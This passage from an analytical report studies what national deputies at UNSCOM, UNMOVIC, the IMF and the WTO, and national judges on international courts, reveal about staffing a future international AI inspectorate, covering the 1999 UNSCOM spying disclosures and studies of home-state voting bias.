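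Duelfer was probably right about the evidence, but a positive report was also inconvenient for his government, which did not want the oil embargo lifted soon. His post was a findings post, because he read and argued over drafts, but it did not carry sign-off, so he could not stop a report that Washington disliked. He did not claim that anyone in Washington had told him to object.

### What Washington supplied

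American help was not automatic. When Gallucci called Washington in 1991, the Pentagon turned him down, by his account with the words "We gave at the office," and he had to look elsewhere for bomb-disposal experts. The American intelligence agencies wanted to question returning inspectors but not to share information with them, and it took two or three months to change their minds. Gallucci could promise that people with clearances, including an American colonel who was chief of operations, would handle the secrets. He thought it also helped that the agencies had seen the inspectors stand up to Iraqi soldiers who fired into the air.

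American intelligence then led a team to a building in Baghdad, where the team found Iraqi designs for a nuclear weapon in September 1991. The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, reports that the American government had given sensitive information about the nuclear programme to Gallucci personally. He planned the mission, though an IAEA official had to be its formal leader. An American deputy was clearly useful here, but Ekeus also saw nearly everything, so Washington could share secrets with a foreigner it trusted.

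The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane and its crews, at a cost Duelfer put at about $7 million a year. UNSCOM could keep the photographs in New York but not take them to Iraq. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia also ran an office in Bahrain, known as Gateway, where inspectors could plan surprise visits. Among other large contributors, Germany and later Chile provided helicopters, and Israel provided information from 1994. By 1995, Duelfer believed, UNSCOM knew more about Iraq's weapons than any government did, but it still needed American equipment.

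The inspectorate had no substitute for Washington's diplomatic and military support. Iraq often let inspectors in only because it feared American bombing. Duelfer could sometimes press his own government for more support. When Washington was slow to deliver help it had promised for a November 1995 inspection, he urged Ekeus to cancel the inspection. Ekeus agreed, and the American agencies became more cooperative.

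### The disclosures of 1998 and 1999

Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, was one of the first to describe UNSCOM's intelligence work in public. The main disclosures came in January 1999, soon after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, when newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to listen to Iraqi communications. The next table groups the claims by how American officials responded.

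| Claim | American answer |
|---|---|
| The United States received intelligence on Iraq from UNSCOM | Acknowledged, as a by-product of inspections |
| Inspectors carried scanners that recorded the radio traffic of Saddam's security forces in 1996 and 1997 | Acknowledged, as help in finding hidden weapons |
| An American on an UNSCOM team installed an automatic listening device in 1998 | Described by unnamed officials; accounts differ |
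| American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system to record army communications | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| The CIA told Duelfer about the antennas but not Ekeus or Butler | No public answer |
| CIA officers on an inspection team may have organised a coup attempt in June 1996 | Officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam |

The acknowledgements appear in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) and *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners, which were meant to find out how Iraq moved weapons and documents before inspectors arrived. Because the security forces that hid these also protected Saddam, the same recording could be useful to both UNSCOM and a government that wanted him gone. Inspectors sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis,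 so UNSCOM could not control what those governments did with them.

The automatic device of 1998 gave Washington more control. It sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of it back to UNSCOM, according to The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*. Press reports differed on who had installed it. Vest and Madsen (1999) noted that one newspaper reported it was a single CIA officer, while *Time* magazine reported it was several people from military intelligence.

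Gellman (1999) described on 2 March a separate operation that UNSCOM had not authorised. From 1996, UNSCOM's cameras at distant Iraqi sites sent pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Citing documents and unnamed American officials, Gellman reported that the technicians who built the stations worked for American intelligence and had hidden antennas in them to pick up ordinary military messages. These messages were useful for planning a war but not for finding banned weapons. In January a senior official had told reporters that everyone the United States placed in UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, but by the time of Gellman's report government spokesmen would not repeat this.

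Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the stations stood in the open, and Iraqi agents were always taking them apart and would have noticed anything odd. According to associates, Butler's reaction was that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had "been played for suckers". The claim about the coup is weaker. It came from Ritter, who, according to CBS News, did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

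### How much the deputy's post mattered

Technicians and equipment collected nearly all the intelligence. If Gellman's account is right, the United States could put antennas into Iraq because UNSCOM depended on it for radio engineers, and an Australian or Egyptian deputy would not have changed that dependence.

The deputy's reported part was smaller but troubling. Gellman's sources said the CIA told Duelfer about the hidden antennas so that headquarters staff would not interfere. If so, Duelfer kept a government's secret from the chairman he served, on a matter that could destroy the organisation. That would clearly conflict with an international official's duties. But the claim rests on anonymous sources. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls, and the camera stations did not come up in his 2000 interview. When asked in that interview whether governments had planted spies, he said that UNSCOM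 requested experts and governments supplied them, apart from one or two political exceptions late on.

According to the same article, Colonel James Moore, another American and UNSCOM's director of operations, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the stations because the engineer would not explain what he was doing. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not say that the quarrel was the reason, but any other American officer at UNSCOM could have concluded that it was.

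Duelfer saw an advantage in secondment, because if an official on loan leaked information, UNSCOM could telephone the lending government and send the person home. Dismissing someone on the UN's own payroll was much harder, and Iraq had bribed at least one such employee. This is a fair point about junior staff, but secondment does not help when the official leaks to the government that lent them.

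Staff from other countries also passed on what they learned. When Sutterlin asked how much of UNSCOM's information reached governments through their nationals, Duelfer replied, "Frankly, a lot." Kay said he had taken British and French intelligence officers into Iraq, and the World Socialist Web Site (1999), which quotes him, adds Russia to the list. Americans passed on more, since no other country supplied so much of the equipment.

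### Iraq and the other permanent members

Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States long before the newspapers did. In October 1997 it complained about the number of "Anglo-Saxons" in the organisation, refused to accept U-2 flights and barred American inspectors. UNSCOM temporarily withdrew its staff. The complaints suited a government that was obstructing inspections, but the disclosures later made some of them look justified.

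In response to that crisis, the Russian member proposed at an emergency meeting of the commissioners that UNSCOM should have five deputies, one for each permanent member. He said this would make it more efficient. The other commissioners did not agree, and Duelfer thought the Russian was plainly acting on instructions. But the demand followed naturally from the American post, because if one great power's national is second-in-command, the others can ask for the same.

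The New York Times (1999) reported that by January 1999 France and Russia wanted to lift the oil embargo in return for a new monitoring system, and that Russia wanted to abolish UNSCOM. China had told the Security Council during the bombing of December 1998 that UNSCOM's head had played a dishonourable part in the crisis. The spying reports gave all three governments a much better argument against inspections but did not create their opposition. French and Russian companies wanted contracts in Iraq, and Duelfer suspected that the three governments feared what inspectors might learn about their past sales.

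Much of the anger was directed at Butler, UNSCOM's Australian chairman, who had reported the day before the bombing that Iraq was not cooperating. The *Washington Post* reported at the time that American officials had helped shape the wording of his report, and Butler rejected any suggestion that it was not objective. If the newspaper was right, the United States influenced UNSCOM's most important finding by talking to the chairman and did not need the deputy.

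### UNMOVIC

In December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, and then rejected Ekeus, Secretary-General Kofi Annan's first choice to lead the new body. The Council settled on Hans Blix, another Swede, who had headed the IAEA until 1997.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
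|---|---|---|
| Staff | Many on loan, paid by their governments | Employed and paid by the UN, under Article 100 |
| Intelligence | Exchanged with several governments | Accepted from governments, with none given in return |
| Second-in-command | Always an American | No American deputy |
| Oversight | 21 commissioners | An advisory College of Commissioners and closer control by the Council |

The new staffing rule was a direct response to the scandal. In March 1999, a UN panel had already urged using UN employees wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Blix still wanted intelligence, because inspectors without it would not know where to look. He described the arrangement as one-way traffic and had a former Canadian intelligence official receive the material. He also hired some former UNSCOM inspectors and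 many people of the same nationalities as UNSCOM's staff, including Americans.

Resolution 1284 made no provision for a deputy. Blix's chief of operations was Demetrius Perricos, a Greek veteran of the IAEA, who became acting head when Blix left in 2003. In place of a post inside the inspectorate, the United States now had a seat on the College of Commissioners, which reviewed the inspectorate's reports a few times a year. *Secretary General Names Iraqi Weapons Commission Advisors* (Aita, 2000) reported that Annan's list of 17 experts for the College included Robert Einhorn, a serving US assistant secretary of state.

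UNMOVIC was more independent of any single government than UNSCOM had been, but no more independent of governments as a group. The Washington Institute, an American research group, noted that the resolution gave the Security Council a much larger role in managing UNMOVIC than it had had in managing UNSCOM. A chairman who lost the Council's support would have had little other backing.

### Washington and Blix in 2002 and 2003

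Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when the United States was already preparing for war. Some American officials distrusted Blix from the start. The *Washington Post* reported in April 2002 that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had asked the CIA to examine Blix's record at the IAEA. Blix wrote in his memoir, *Disarming Iraq* (2004), that Vice-President Dick Cheney told him in October 2002 that the United States was ready to discredit the inspections if they did not work.

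Washington also tried to get its people back into the inspections. An early American draft of the next Council resolution would have let any permanent member ask to have a representative on any inspection team. Other members objected, and the final text, resolution 1441, only invited governments to recommend sites and people to interview. The United States evidently wanted a presence on the teams but did not insist on one, and it voted for the resolution on 8 November 2002.

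UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. In January 2003 Blix reported that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. This helped the American case for invasion, and American officials quoted it with approval. In March he reported better cooperation and said the remaining work would take months, but the United States disregarded this and invaded on 20 March.

An American deputy probably would not have made the second report harder to ignore. A 1998 law had made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy. In July 2002, British officials recorded that Washington now saw military action as inevitable. In August, before the inspectors had returned, Cheney said publicly that their return would provide no assurance that Iraq was complying. The IAEA did have an American head of management, but when it reported in March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear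 programme, Cheney said on television that its Director General was wrong.

UNMOVIC may have received less information because it was independent. The CIA admitted in 2004 that it had not told the inspectors about 21 of the 105 sites it considered most suspicious. An American deputy with clearances might have got more information from the agency, as Gallucci did in 1991. But Gallucci also had to wait months for help, and in 2002 the American government had less reason to want the inspections to succeed. Knowing about more sites would not have changed the result much either. Duelfer led the American search of Iraq after the invasion, and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

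American policy was no more deferential to UNSCOM when an American was its deputy. In March 1997, when Duelfer held that post, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. That position made a clean report less useful to Iraq, whoever had reviewed it.

Comparing UNSCOM with UNMOVIC cannot isolate the effect of the deputy's post, because the staffing rules, the chairman and the American president also changed. The comparison also doesn't cover the case that matters most for an AI inspectorate, in which an inspected country has one of its nationals in a senior post. Iraq was inspected but had no post, and the United States had a post but no inspectors in its own laboratories, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a finding against a country whose national had helped to review it.

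The case is better evidence of how other states react to one country's prominence in an inspectorate. Iraq complained about Americans, Russia demanded five deputies, and staff on loan were later distrusted. Iraq had to accept American prominence for years because it had lost a war. China is not in that position and could refuse to join an AI inspectorate whose American deputy would see what the inspectors found in Chinese laboratories.

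## American and Chinese deputies at the IMF and the WTO

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO) each have both an American and a Chinese deputy, whereas UNSCOM had only an American one. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and reviews its members' economies, usually every year. The WTO administers trade agreements and helps members settle disputes about them. The table covers the period since each body first had a Chinese deputy.

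| Post | Holder | Term | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF first deputy (United States) | David Lipton | 2011–2020 | White House adviser |
| | Geoffrey Okamoto | 2020–2022 | US Treasury official |
| | Gita Gopinath | 2022–August 2025 | IMF chief economist |
| | Daniel Katz | From October 2025 | Chief of staff to the US Treasury Secretary |
| IMF deputy (China) | Zhu Min | 2011–2016 | Central bank deputy governor, then IMF adviser |
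| | Zhang Tao | 2016–2021 | Central bank deputy governor |
| | Li Bo | 2021–November 2026 | Central bank deputy governor |
| | Liao Min | Proposed from December 2026 | Vice-minister of finance |
| WTO deputy (United States) | David Shark | 2013–2017 | US trade diplomat |
| | Alan Wolff | 2017–2021 | Trade lawyer |
| | Angela Ellard | 2021–2025 | Trade counsel in Congress |
| | Jennifer Nordquist | From October 2025 | White House economic adviser |
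| WTO deputy (China) | Yi Xiaozhun | 2013–2021 | Ambassador to the WTO |
| | Zhang Xiangchen | From June 2021 | Vice-minister of commerce |

All six Chinese nationals had been senior officials in their government. The Americans' backgrounds are more varied. Gopinath came from academic economics and Wolff from private practice, but the two who took office in October 2025 both came directly from the Trump administration.

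### How China got a deputy at the IMF

By convention, the IMF's managing director is European and the first deputy managing director is American. Every managing director since 1946 has come from Europe, and an American has ranked second since the IMF created a deputy post in 1949. In return, Europe accepts an American president of the World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation.

China's post dates from the leadership contest of 2011. Many emerging economies objected to another European, and Christine Lagarde of France needed some of their votes against a Mexican rival. China's central bank governor said publicly before the vote that China supported her. Within weeks of winning, she named Zhu Min to a new deputy post. The other deputies below the American were a Japanese official and Nemat Shafik, who had American, British and Egyptian nationality, according to the AFP report in Dawn. The timing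 suggests a bargain like those reported at the UN, but Lagarde had also promised to give the large emerging economies more power in general, and appointing a Chinese official was an obvious way to begin.

Lagarde added a deputy's post for China without taking one from another country, much as Guterres later created the counter-terrorism office for Russia. She did not need a new department, because IMF deputies divide countries and subjects among themselves. When the IMF's head proposed Li Bo to succeed Zhang Tao in 2021, the Russian news agency TASS concluded that one deputy's post was informally reserved for China.

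On 28 October 2026 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria, proposed Liao Min to succeed Li from 1 December. According to Yicai Global's *IMF Nominates China's Vice Finance Minister Liao Min*, he would be the fourth Chinese national in the post. Fakti.bg's *Kristalina Georgieva replaces deputy at IMF* notes that the appointment still had to go through the IMF's own procedure. Liao took part in China's tariff talks with the United States in 2025. Katz had been central to American negotiations with China, according to the IMF (2025) announcement of his nomination. Liao's appointment would therefore put two people who had recently negotiated for opposite sides on the same management team.

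### Who handles the reviews of the two countries

For the latest review of China, a staff team held talks in Beijing and Shanghai from 1 to 10 December 2025. Two senior department officials approved its report. Management, meaning the managing director and the deputies, must also approve such reports before they go to the Executive Board, according to an IMF (2025) press release on the visit. The Board's directors represent the member governments, and the United States and China each have their own director. The Board discussed the report on 13 February 2026. Georgieva chaired the meeting and summarised the directors' views for the Chinese government, which agreed to let the IMF publish the staff report.

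Georgieva holds the strongest position in this process, since she heads the management that approves the report and also chairs the Board. The deputies' part is harder to establish, because the IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) names the two department officials who approved the report but not the deputy who handled it for management. It records that Katz, like Georgieva, held "high-level meetings" during the visit. Until two months before the visit, Katz had been the US Treasury's "point person on China", in the words of Acharya and Jackson of Reuters. So the IMF evidently did not expect its American deputy to keep out of the Chinese review.

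The report's list of participants does not include Li Bo. He may have stood aside because the review concerned his own country, or China may have been someone else's responsibility, since Li covered only about 90 of the IMF's 191 members. The evidence on the American side is just as thin. Georgieva met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, and then presented the review of the United States herself in February 2026. Neither Fitzgerald's *IMF says US economy buoyant but flags risks* (2026) nor The Korea Herald's *IMF urges US to work with partners to ease trade restrictions* mentions Katz in its account of the occasion.

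A rule that deputies stand aside from reviews of their own countries would not have kept Katz out of the meetings in China. China has more reason to worry about an American deputy's influence over the review of China than over the review of the United States. An AI inspectorate with an American and a Chinese deputy would need to exclude both from American and Chinese cases, which would leave them with no part in the cases that matter most.

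### Pressure on the reviews

China won its best-known dispute with the IMF in 2009, two years before it had a deputy there. In June 2007 the Board decided, over China's objection, that staff should say when a currency was fundamentally misaligned. The US Treasury had campaigned for tougher treatment of exchange rates and was widely understood to be targeting China's currency. The IMF then completed no review of China until July 2009, a month after it told staff they no longer had to use the label. An American was first deputy throughout, but Washington did not get the conclusion it wanted. China could delay its review because the IMF needs the cooperation of the country it is reviewing.

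In a 2011 study, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office mainly blamed groupthink and weak analysis for the IMF's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis. But some staff told the evaluators that there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest shareholders, and the evaluators thought self-censorship mattered even where no government had applied pressure. The United States has about a sixth of the IMF's votes, enough to block its most important decisions, so staff had reason to be careful about criticising it whoever the first deputy was.

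The clearest allegation of pressure on behalf of China concerns the World Bank. In 2021 lawyers hired by the bank's board concluded that its leaders had pushed staff to improve China's place in the 2018 edition of the bank's ranking of business regulation. China stayed at 78th instead of falling to 85th. At the time, the bank was seeking more capital from its members, including China. The lawyers' account centred on the president's office and on Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, although one of its managing directors was also a Chinese national. Georgieva denied wrongdoing, and the IMF's Board reviewed the evidence and kept her as head of the IMF. If the lawyers were right, China benefited because the bank's leaders wanted its goodwill, and it didn't need its own national to intervene.

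American first deputies have not always taken Washington's side on China either. In May 2015 Lipton announced in Beijing that the IMF no longer considered the renminbi, China's currency, undervalued. The US Treasury had called it significantly undervalued the month before. In August 2019, when Lipton was acting managing director, the IMF published a review that found the currency's 2018 level broadly in line with economic fundamentals. Four days earlier, the Treasury had labelled China a currency manipulator. Lipton did not owe his post to the Trump administration, which may have made the 2019 disagreement easier, but in 2015 he contradicted the administration he had worked for.

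The review of February 2026 is more ambiguous. Bessent had publicly demanded in April 2025 that the IMF be harder on China, and Katz moved from Bessent's office to the IMF that October. In February the staff estimated that the renminbi was undervalued by 16 per cent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IMF Says China's Economic Policies Burden Global Economy...Renminbi Undervalued by 16%*, and criticised the harm China's trade surplus did to other countries. An article in The Edge Singapore said some of this matched criticisms made by several American administrations.

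The criticism is consistent with American influence, but the figures had also changed. The IMF estimates that China's current account surplus, which measures trade and income flows with the rest of the world, grew from 1.4 per cent of its economy in 2023 to 3.3 per cent in 2025. In November, economists at Goldman Sachs had reached a similar view of the harm to other countries. Katz's arrival gives China a reason to suspect him, but the criticism can be explained without it.

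### How the two governments respond to criticism

China's director on the IMF Board, Zhang Zhengxin, rejected the criticism. He attributed the growth in exports mainly to competitiveness and innovation, and partly to American trade policy, according to Newswav's *IMF urges China to pivot towards consumer-led expansion*. China still let the IMF publish the report, along with his statement. It objected openly but stayed in the process, which is about as much acceptance as an inspectorate could hope for after an adverse finding.

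Disagreement has few consequences here, however, because IMF reviews consist mostly of advice. Staff told China to spend more on households, and China can ignore that advice without breaking any agreement. Members do have a treaty obligation not to manipulate exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, but the IMF has never formally found a member in breach of it. Neither government has therefore had to respond to the kind of accusation an AI inspectorate might make.

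The American review of 2026 was the first since 2024. Press accounts do not explain the gap, but a year of rapidly changing tariffs and a government shutdown could well be the reason. IMF staff expected budget deficits of 7 to 8 per cent of GDP over the next few years, more than twice Bessent's target, and thought government debt could reach 140 per cent of GDP by 2031, according to The Nation's *IMF warns US deficit may stay at 7-8% of GDP*. They also asked Washington to apply national-security trade restrictions narrowly. Georgieva praised American companies and shared the government's concern about the trade deficit. But on the budget, the IMF contradicted Bessent, for whom its second-in-command had worked five months earlier.

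In October 2026 Georgieva put the United States among the "worst offenders" on public debt. David Zervos, a counsellor to Bessent, answered that people should remember how "messy" the IMF's past forecasts had been, according to International Business Times' *The IMF Called on the U.S. to Reduce Spending. Washington Pushed Back* (2026). Bessent's former chief of staff had been first deputy for a year by then, but his presence had not prevented the criticism or made the Treasury more willing to accept it.

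### The WTO's four deputies

The WTO's Director General chooses four deputies. In 2021 VOV World described the usual balance as one each from the United States, China and the European Union, and one from a developing country elsewhere. The American place is the oldest, because an American has been a deputy almost continuously since the WTO opened in 1995.

China joined the WTO in 2001 but waited twelve years for a deputy. GlobalCapital's *New WTO chief announces his choice of deputies* reported that Pascal Lamy chose an American, a Chilean, a Rwandan and an Indian in 2005. He kept all four for his second term. Lamy was French, so Europe already had the top job. His Brazilian successor, Roberto Azevêdo, appointed Yi Xiaozhun in 2013, when China was overtaking the United States as the largest trader in goods. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria took over in March 2021 and ended the contracts of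 all four deputies that month. She then appointed another American and another Chinese national. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that a tribunal has since ordered the WTO to compensate two of the four former deputies.

Both governments treat the appointments as partly their own. The US Trade Representative singled out Ellard for praise in 2021. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that Zhang Xiangchen's appointment confirmed China's constructive role in the WTO (CGTN, *China's Zhang Xiangchen appointed WTO deputy chief*, 2021). In July 2025 Okonjo-Iweala replaced Ellard with Nordquist, who was working at the White House. She also reappointed Zhang, Jean-Marie Paugam of France and Johanna Hill of El Salvador, and all four deputies' terms run to 2029. Kanth's *WTO* (2025), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, cites anonymous trade envoys who thought that choosing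 Nordquist had brought Okonjo-Iweala closer to the Trump administration.

A country with a deputy at the WTO has no fixed department there, whereas at the UN China has kept economic and social affairs. Karl Brauner, a German, supervised the two legal divisions that work on disputes, while Wolff handled agriculture, the environment and new members. Ellard later took charge of dispute settlement. Nordquist supervised the Legal Affairs Division until November 2025, when Okonjo-Iweala moved it to Paugam in an internal memo and gave Nordquist the Trade Policies Review Division instead. Kanth, whose news service saw the memo, writes that it gave no reasons. A Director General who can reassign divisions in this way can give a government the deputy it demands and still keep that deputy away from sensitive work.

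In each dispute, a panel of three people, not a deputy, decides whether a member has broken the rules, and the members as a group adopt the panel's report. The WTO (2015) annual report describes its secretariat as having no decision-making powers, which understates the staff's influence. The trade scholars Joost Pauwelyn and Krzysztof Pelc argued in 2022 that secretariat lawyers do much of the research and drafting for panels. But a deputy who supervises these lawyers has no power to approve or reject a panel's conclusions.

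Nordquist's new division does work more like the IMF's reviews, because its staff write regular reports on each member's trade policies. Members have agreed that nobody may use these reports to enforce the rules. In 2024, while Zhang was a deputy, the staff wrote that they could not get a clear picture of China's support for several industries. Nordquist, an American, now supervises the staff who will write the next report on China.

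### The dispute over an acting head

In 2020 the WTO's members could not agree on which of the four deputies should run it after Azevêdo left at the end of August, a year early. Under the WTO's procedures, they were to pick one as acting Director General until they agreed on a successor. According to press reports at the time, the United States insisted on Wolff, many other members preferred Brauner, and China would not accept an American. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member could block a choice. The four deputies stayed in their existing roles, and the WTO had no head for six months.

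The vacancy lasted so long partly because the Trump administration then blocked Okonjo-Iweala, whom nearly all other members supported. The Biden administration dropped the objection in February 2021.

Wolff and Yi worked side by side throughout a trade war between their governments, and the secretariat kept running without a director-general, so parity worked well in those respects. But each government apparently thought that promoting either deputy would upset the balance, even for a few months in a job with little formal power. The WTO could manage without a director-general because its members make the decisions. An inspectorate whose findings need the director's sign-off would have had to stop issuing them, and a state expecting an adverse finding would have reason to prolong the vacancy.

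### Blocked appeals and unpaid dues

WTO members could once appeal a panel's ruling to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. The United States said the judges had exceeded their authority, and from 2017 it refused to let members fill vacancies. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. Shark and then Wolff were deputies during this period. On 25 July 2025, the day Okonjo-Iweala announced Nordquist's appointment, the United States blocked for the 89th time a proposal from 130 countries to start filling the seats. The administration did not even postpone its objection, although the post was going to an official from its own White House.

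Having an American deputy in charge of dispute settlement evidently gave Washington no reason to accept the rulings against its steel and aluminium tariffs. In December 2022 panels found that the tariffs broke WTO rules, in cases that China and three other members had brought. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and said that the WTO had no business judging American national security. It then appealed to the Appellate Body, which the United States had helped to disable, so the rulings never took effect. The deputy responsible for dispute settlement in this period was Ellard, an American with long service in Congress, but the panels made the rulings, so Washington was not rejecting her judgement.

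Ellard also oversaw the WTO's budget. In March 2025 Reuters reported that the United States had paused its payments to the WTO for 2024 and 2025. The Trump administration was reviewing American support for all international organisations, so the pause was probably not a protest against the WTO in particular. But the WTO was not exempted for having an American deputy.

China holds a deputy's post on the same terms as the United States but has behaved quite differently, so the posts cannot explain the contrast. China joined the interim arrangement under which a group of members settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, while the United States has stayed out. As a large exporter facing tariffs in many countries, China has good reason to want rulings that bind others.

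## What studies measure about nationality and decisions

Case histories like those of the IMF and the WTO cannot isolate the effect of a senior post, because the governments differ in too many other ways. Statistical studies can do better by comparing many similar decisions, some made by people with a national stake and others by people without one. International courts provide the most useful data, because a judgment is much like an inspectorate's finding and judges from several countries vote on the same evidence.

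### Judges at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states. It has fifteen judges, no two from the same country. If a state in a case has no national on the bench, it may appoint an ad hoc judge, who has a full vote in that case only.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, tested whether judges favour the states that appoint them. The legally correct vote is rarely obvious, so they compared judges with each other. If judges are unbiased, a French judge should be no more likely than a Brazilian judge to vote for France.

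Their earlier draft, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), covers the 56 cases in which the judges had voted on a question of substance. Judges voted for a party about 50 per cent of the time when they had no connection with it, and 85 to 90 per cent when it was their home state. A 1969 study cited in the draft put the home-state figure at 82 per cent.

A gap of 35 to 40 percentage points is very large, but it doesn't prove that governments told judges how to vote. A government knows the dispute when it appoints an ad hoc judge, so it can choose a lawyer who sincerely agrees with its position. Judges may also find arguments from their own legal tradition more convincing. The data cannot separate these explanations from loyalty or pressure. For an AI inspectorate, the distinction matters mostly in choosing a remedy, since a ban on government instructions would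 not affect sincere agreement.

Posner and de Figueiredo also looked at judges whose own country was not involved, and found strong evidence that these judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. In the draft, they also reported strong evidence that judges favour states with similar political systems, but in the published article they list only favouritism towards the appointing state and towards similarly wealthy states as strong findings. The draft's evidence for favouritism based on regional and military alignments was weak. The home-state effect is therefore by far the best-supported result.

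Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, examined newer cases, decided from 2005 to 2016, and again found strong evidence that judges favour their home or appointing states. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, studied alignment more generally, using divided votes up to January 2023. He estimated each judge's position on a scale, placing judges who often voted together close to each other, and compared these positions with earlier estimates of countries' positions based on their UN General Assembly votes. The judges divided along similar lines to their governments.

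Dyevre's method leaves out unanimous votes, so it shows only how judges divide when they disagree and may make the court look more political than it usually is. Even so, his result suggests that having officials stand aside from cases about their own country may not be enough. That rule would deal with the largest measured effect, but a Canadian or a Russian reviewing a finding about the United States might also be biased.

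### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights mostly hears complaints by individuals against governments. Each member state has one judge, who sits on every case against that state that gets a full hearing. In this respect, the court resembles an inspectorate in which an official from the inspected state always helps decide the finding.

In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten used a new dataset of dissents to look for several kinds of bias. He found no evidence that judges systematically followed cultural or geopolitical loyalties, but some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party. Judges from formerly communist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments. Voeten thought they wanted to correct a particular set of injustices.

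The study's main weakness is that dissents reveal only the disagreements that remain after the judges' private discussions. A judge who persuades colleagues to soften a ruling and then joins them looks impartial in the data. An inspectorate that published only final reports would have the same problem.

At the time, the court's judges served six-year terms and could be reappointed only if their own government nominated them again. A reform in 2010 replaced this with a single nine-year term. Øyvind Stiansen (2022), in *(Non)renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights*, found that the change made judges more independent of their governments. This fits Voeten's result on insecure careers. A single term could also be a simple way to protect the independence of an inspectorate's officials, although it does not help much if an official still hopes for a ministry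 job afterwards.

### The effect of who makes the appointment

In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev gave professional arbitrators a hypothetical case and randomly varied which side had supposedly appointed them. The arbitrators tended to favour that side. Because the appointments were random, the result cannot be explained by parties choosing arbitrators who already sympathised with them. However, the arbitrators had no real money or reputation at stake, and the experiment tested the effect of appointment, not nationality.

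Winter sports provide a larger set of real decisions. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Eric Zitzewitz, 2006) compared the scores that judges of different nationalities gave the same performance. Judges gave their compatriots higher scores than the other judges did. Biased judges were less likely to work at the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges, but more likely to in figure skating, where national federations chose them. The other ski-jumping judges also compensated for a biased colleague, whereas figure-skating judges appeared to trade votes.

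The comparison between the two sports bears directly on the difference between reserving a post for a nationality and letting the government choose the person. A government that chooses can reward the bias that a central appointing body would want to screen out. However, the comparison covers only two sports, and a medal matters less than an arms-control violation.

### One vote among fifteen and one signature

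Even a judge who always votes for the home state rarely decides a case alone. On a court of fifteen where the other fourteen judges vote independently of each other, that judge's vote changes the result only if the others split seven to seven. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, that happens about 21 per cent of the time. If each has a 70 per cent chance of voting against the state, it happens about 6 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it happens about once in 6,000 cases.

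One biased judge matters less when the evidence is clearer, but an official with sign-off can block a finding with a single refusal, however clear the evidence is. This is the main reason the court studies may understate the risk from a biased official whose sign-off is required for findings. The studies measure how judges vote, and the effect of a vote depends on how many other votes are counted.

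Real judges do not vote independently. They read the same file, which makes an even split less likely, but they also argue with each other, and a determined national judge may persuade several colleagues. In courts with large professional staffs, the lawyers who draft for the judges can also shape a ruling without voting. At the International Court of Justice, both parties often have a judge on the bench, and their votes then tend to cancel out. American and Chinese officials would not cancel out if each could block a finding alone, because one could protect the United States and the other could protect China.

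### Commissioners and budgets

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has one commissioner from each member state. Commissioners promise to be independent of their governments, much as UN officials do under Article 100. Each is responsible for a policy area, but only the agriculture commissioner had sole responsibility for a specific fund, which paid for farm support. In *Towards the Greater Good?*, Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018) asked whether that commissioner's home country received more money.

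A study published by the American Economic Association compared countries' shares of the EU budget with and without one of their nationals in a particular commissioner's post. It found that holding the post raised a country's share of the whole budget by one percentage point, worth an average of €850 million a year.

Countries that care most about farm money might try hardest to get the agriculture post, and might have received more money even without it. Gehring and Schneider found no sign that commissioners' countries were already gaining before the appointment, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The result also depends on a small number of agriculture commissioners.

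This is the best evidence that the holder of one senior executive post can change an outcome for the home country. But a budget is easier to skew than an inspection finding. Negotiators can move money in small amounts, and there can be a respectable policy reason for a choice that favours one country. An inspector who ignores a measurement has to explain why to colleagues who can repeat it. Wording, timing and the choice of sites to visit are more like a budget, because several options may be defensible.

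Robert Thomson's studies of the Commission found a similar tendency in legislation. The Commission's positions were fairly close to those of the responsible commissioner's home country. This could be influence, or governments may have obtained policy areas where they already agreed with the Commission.

### Holding a post and using it

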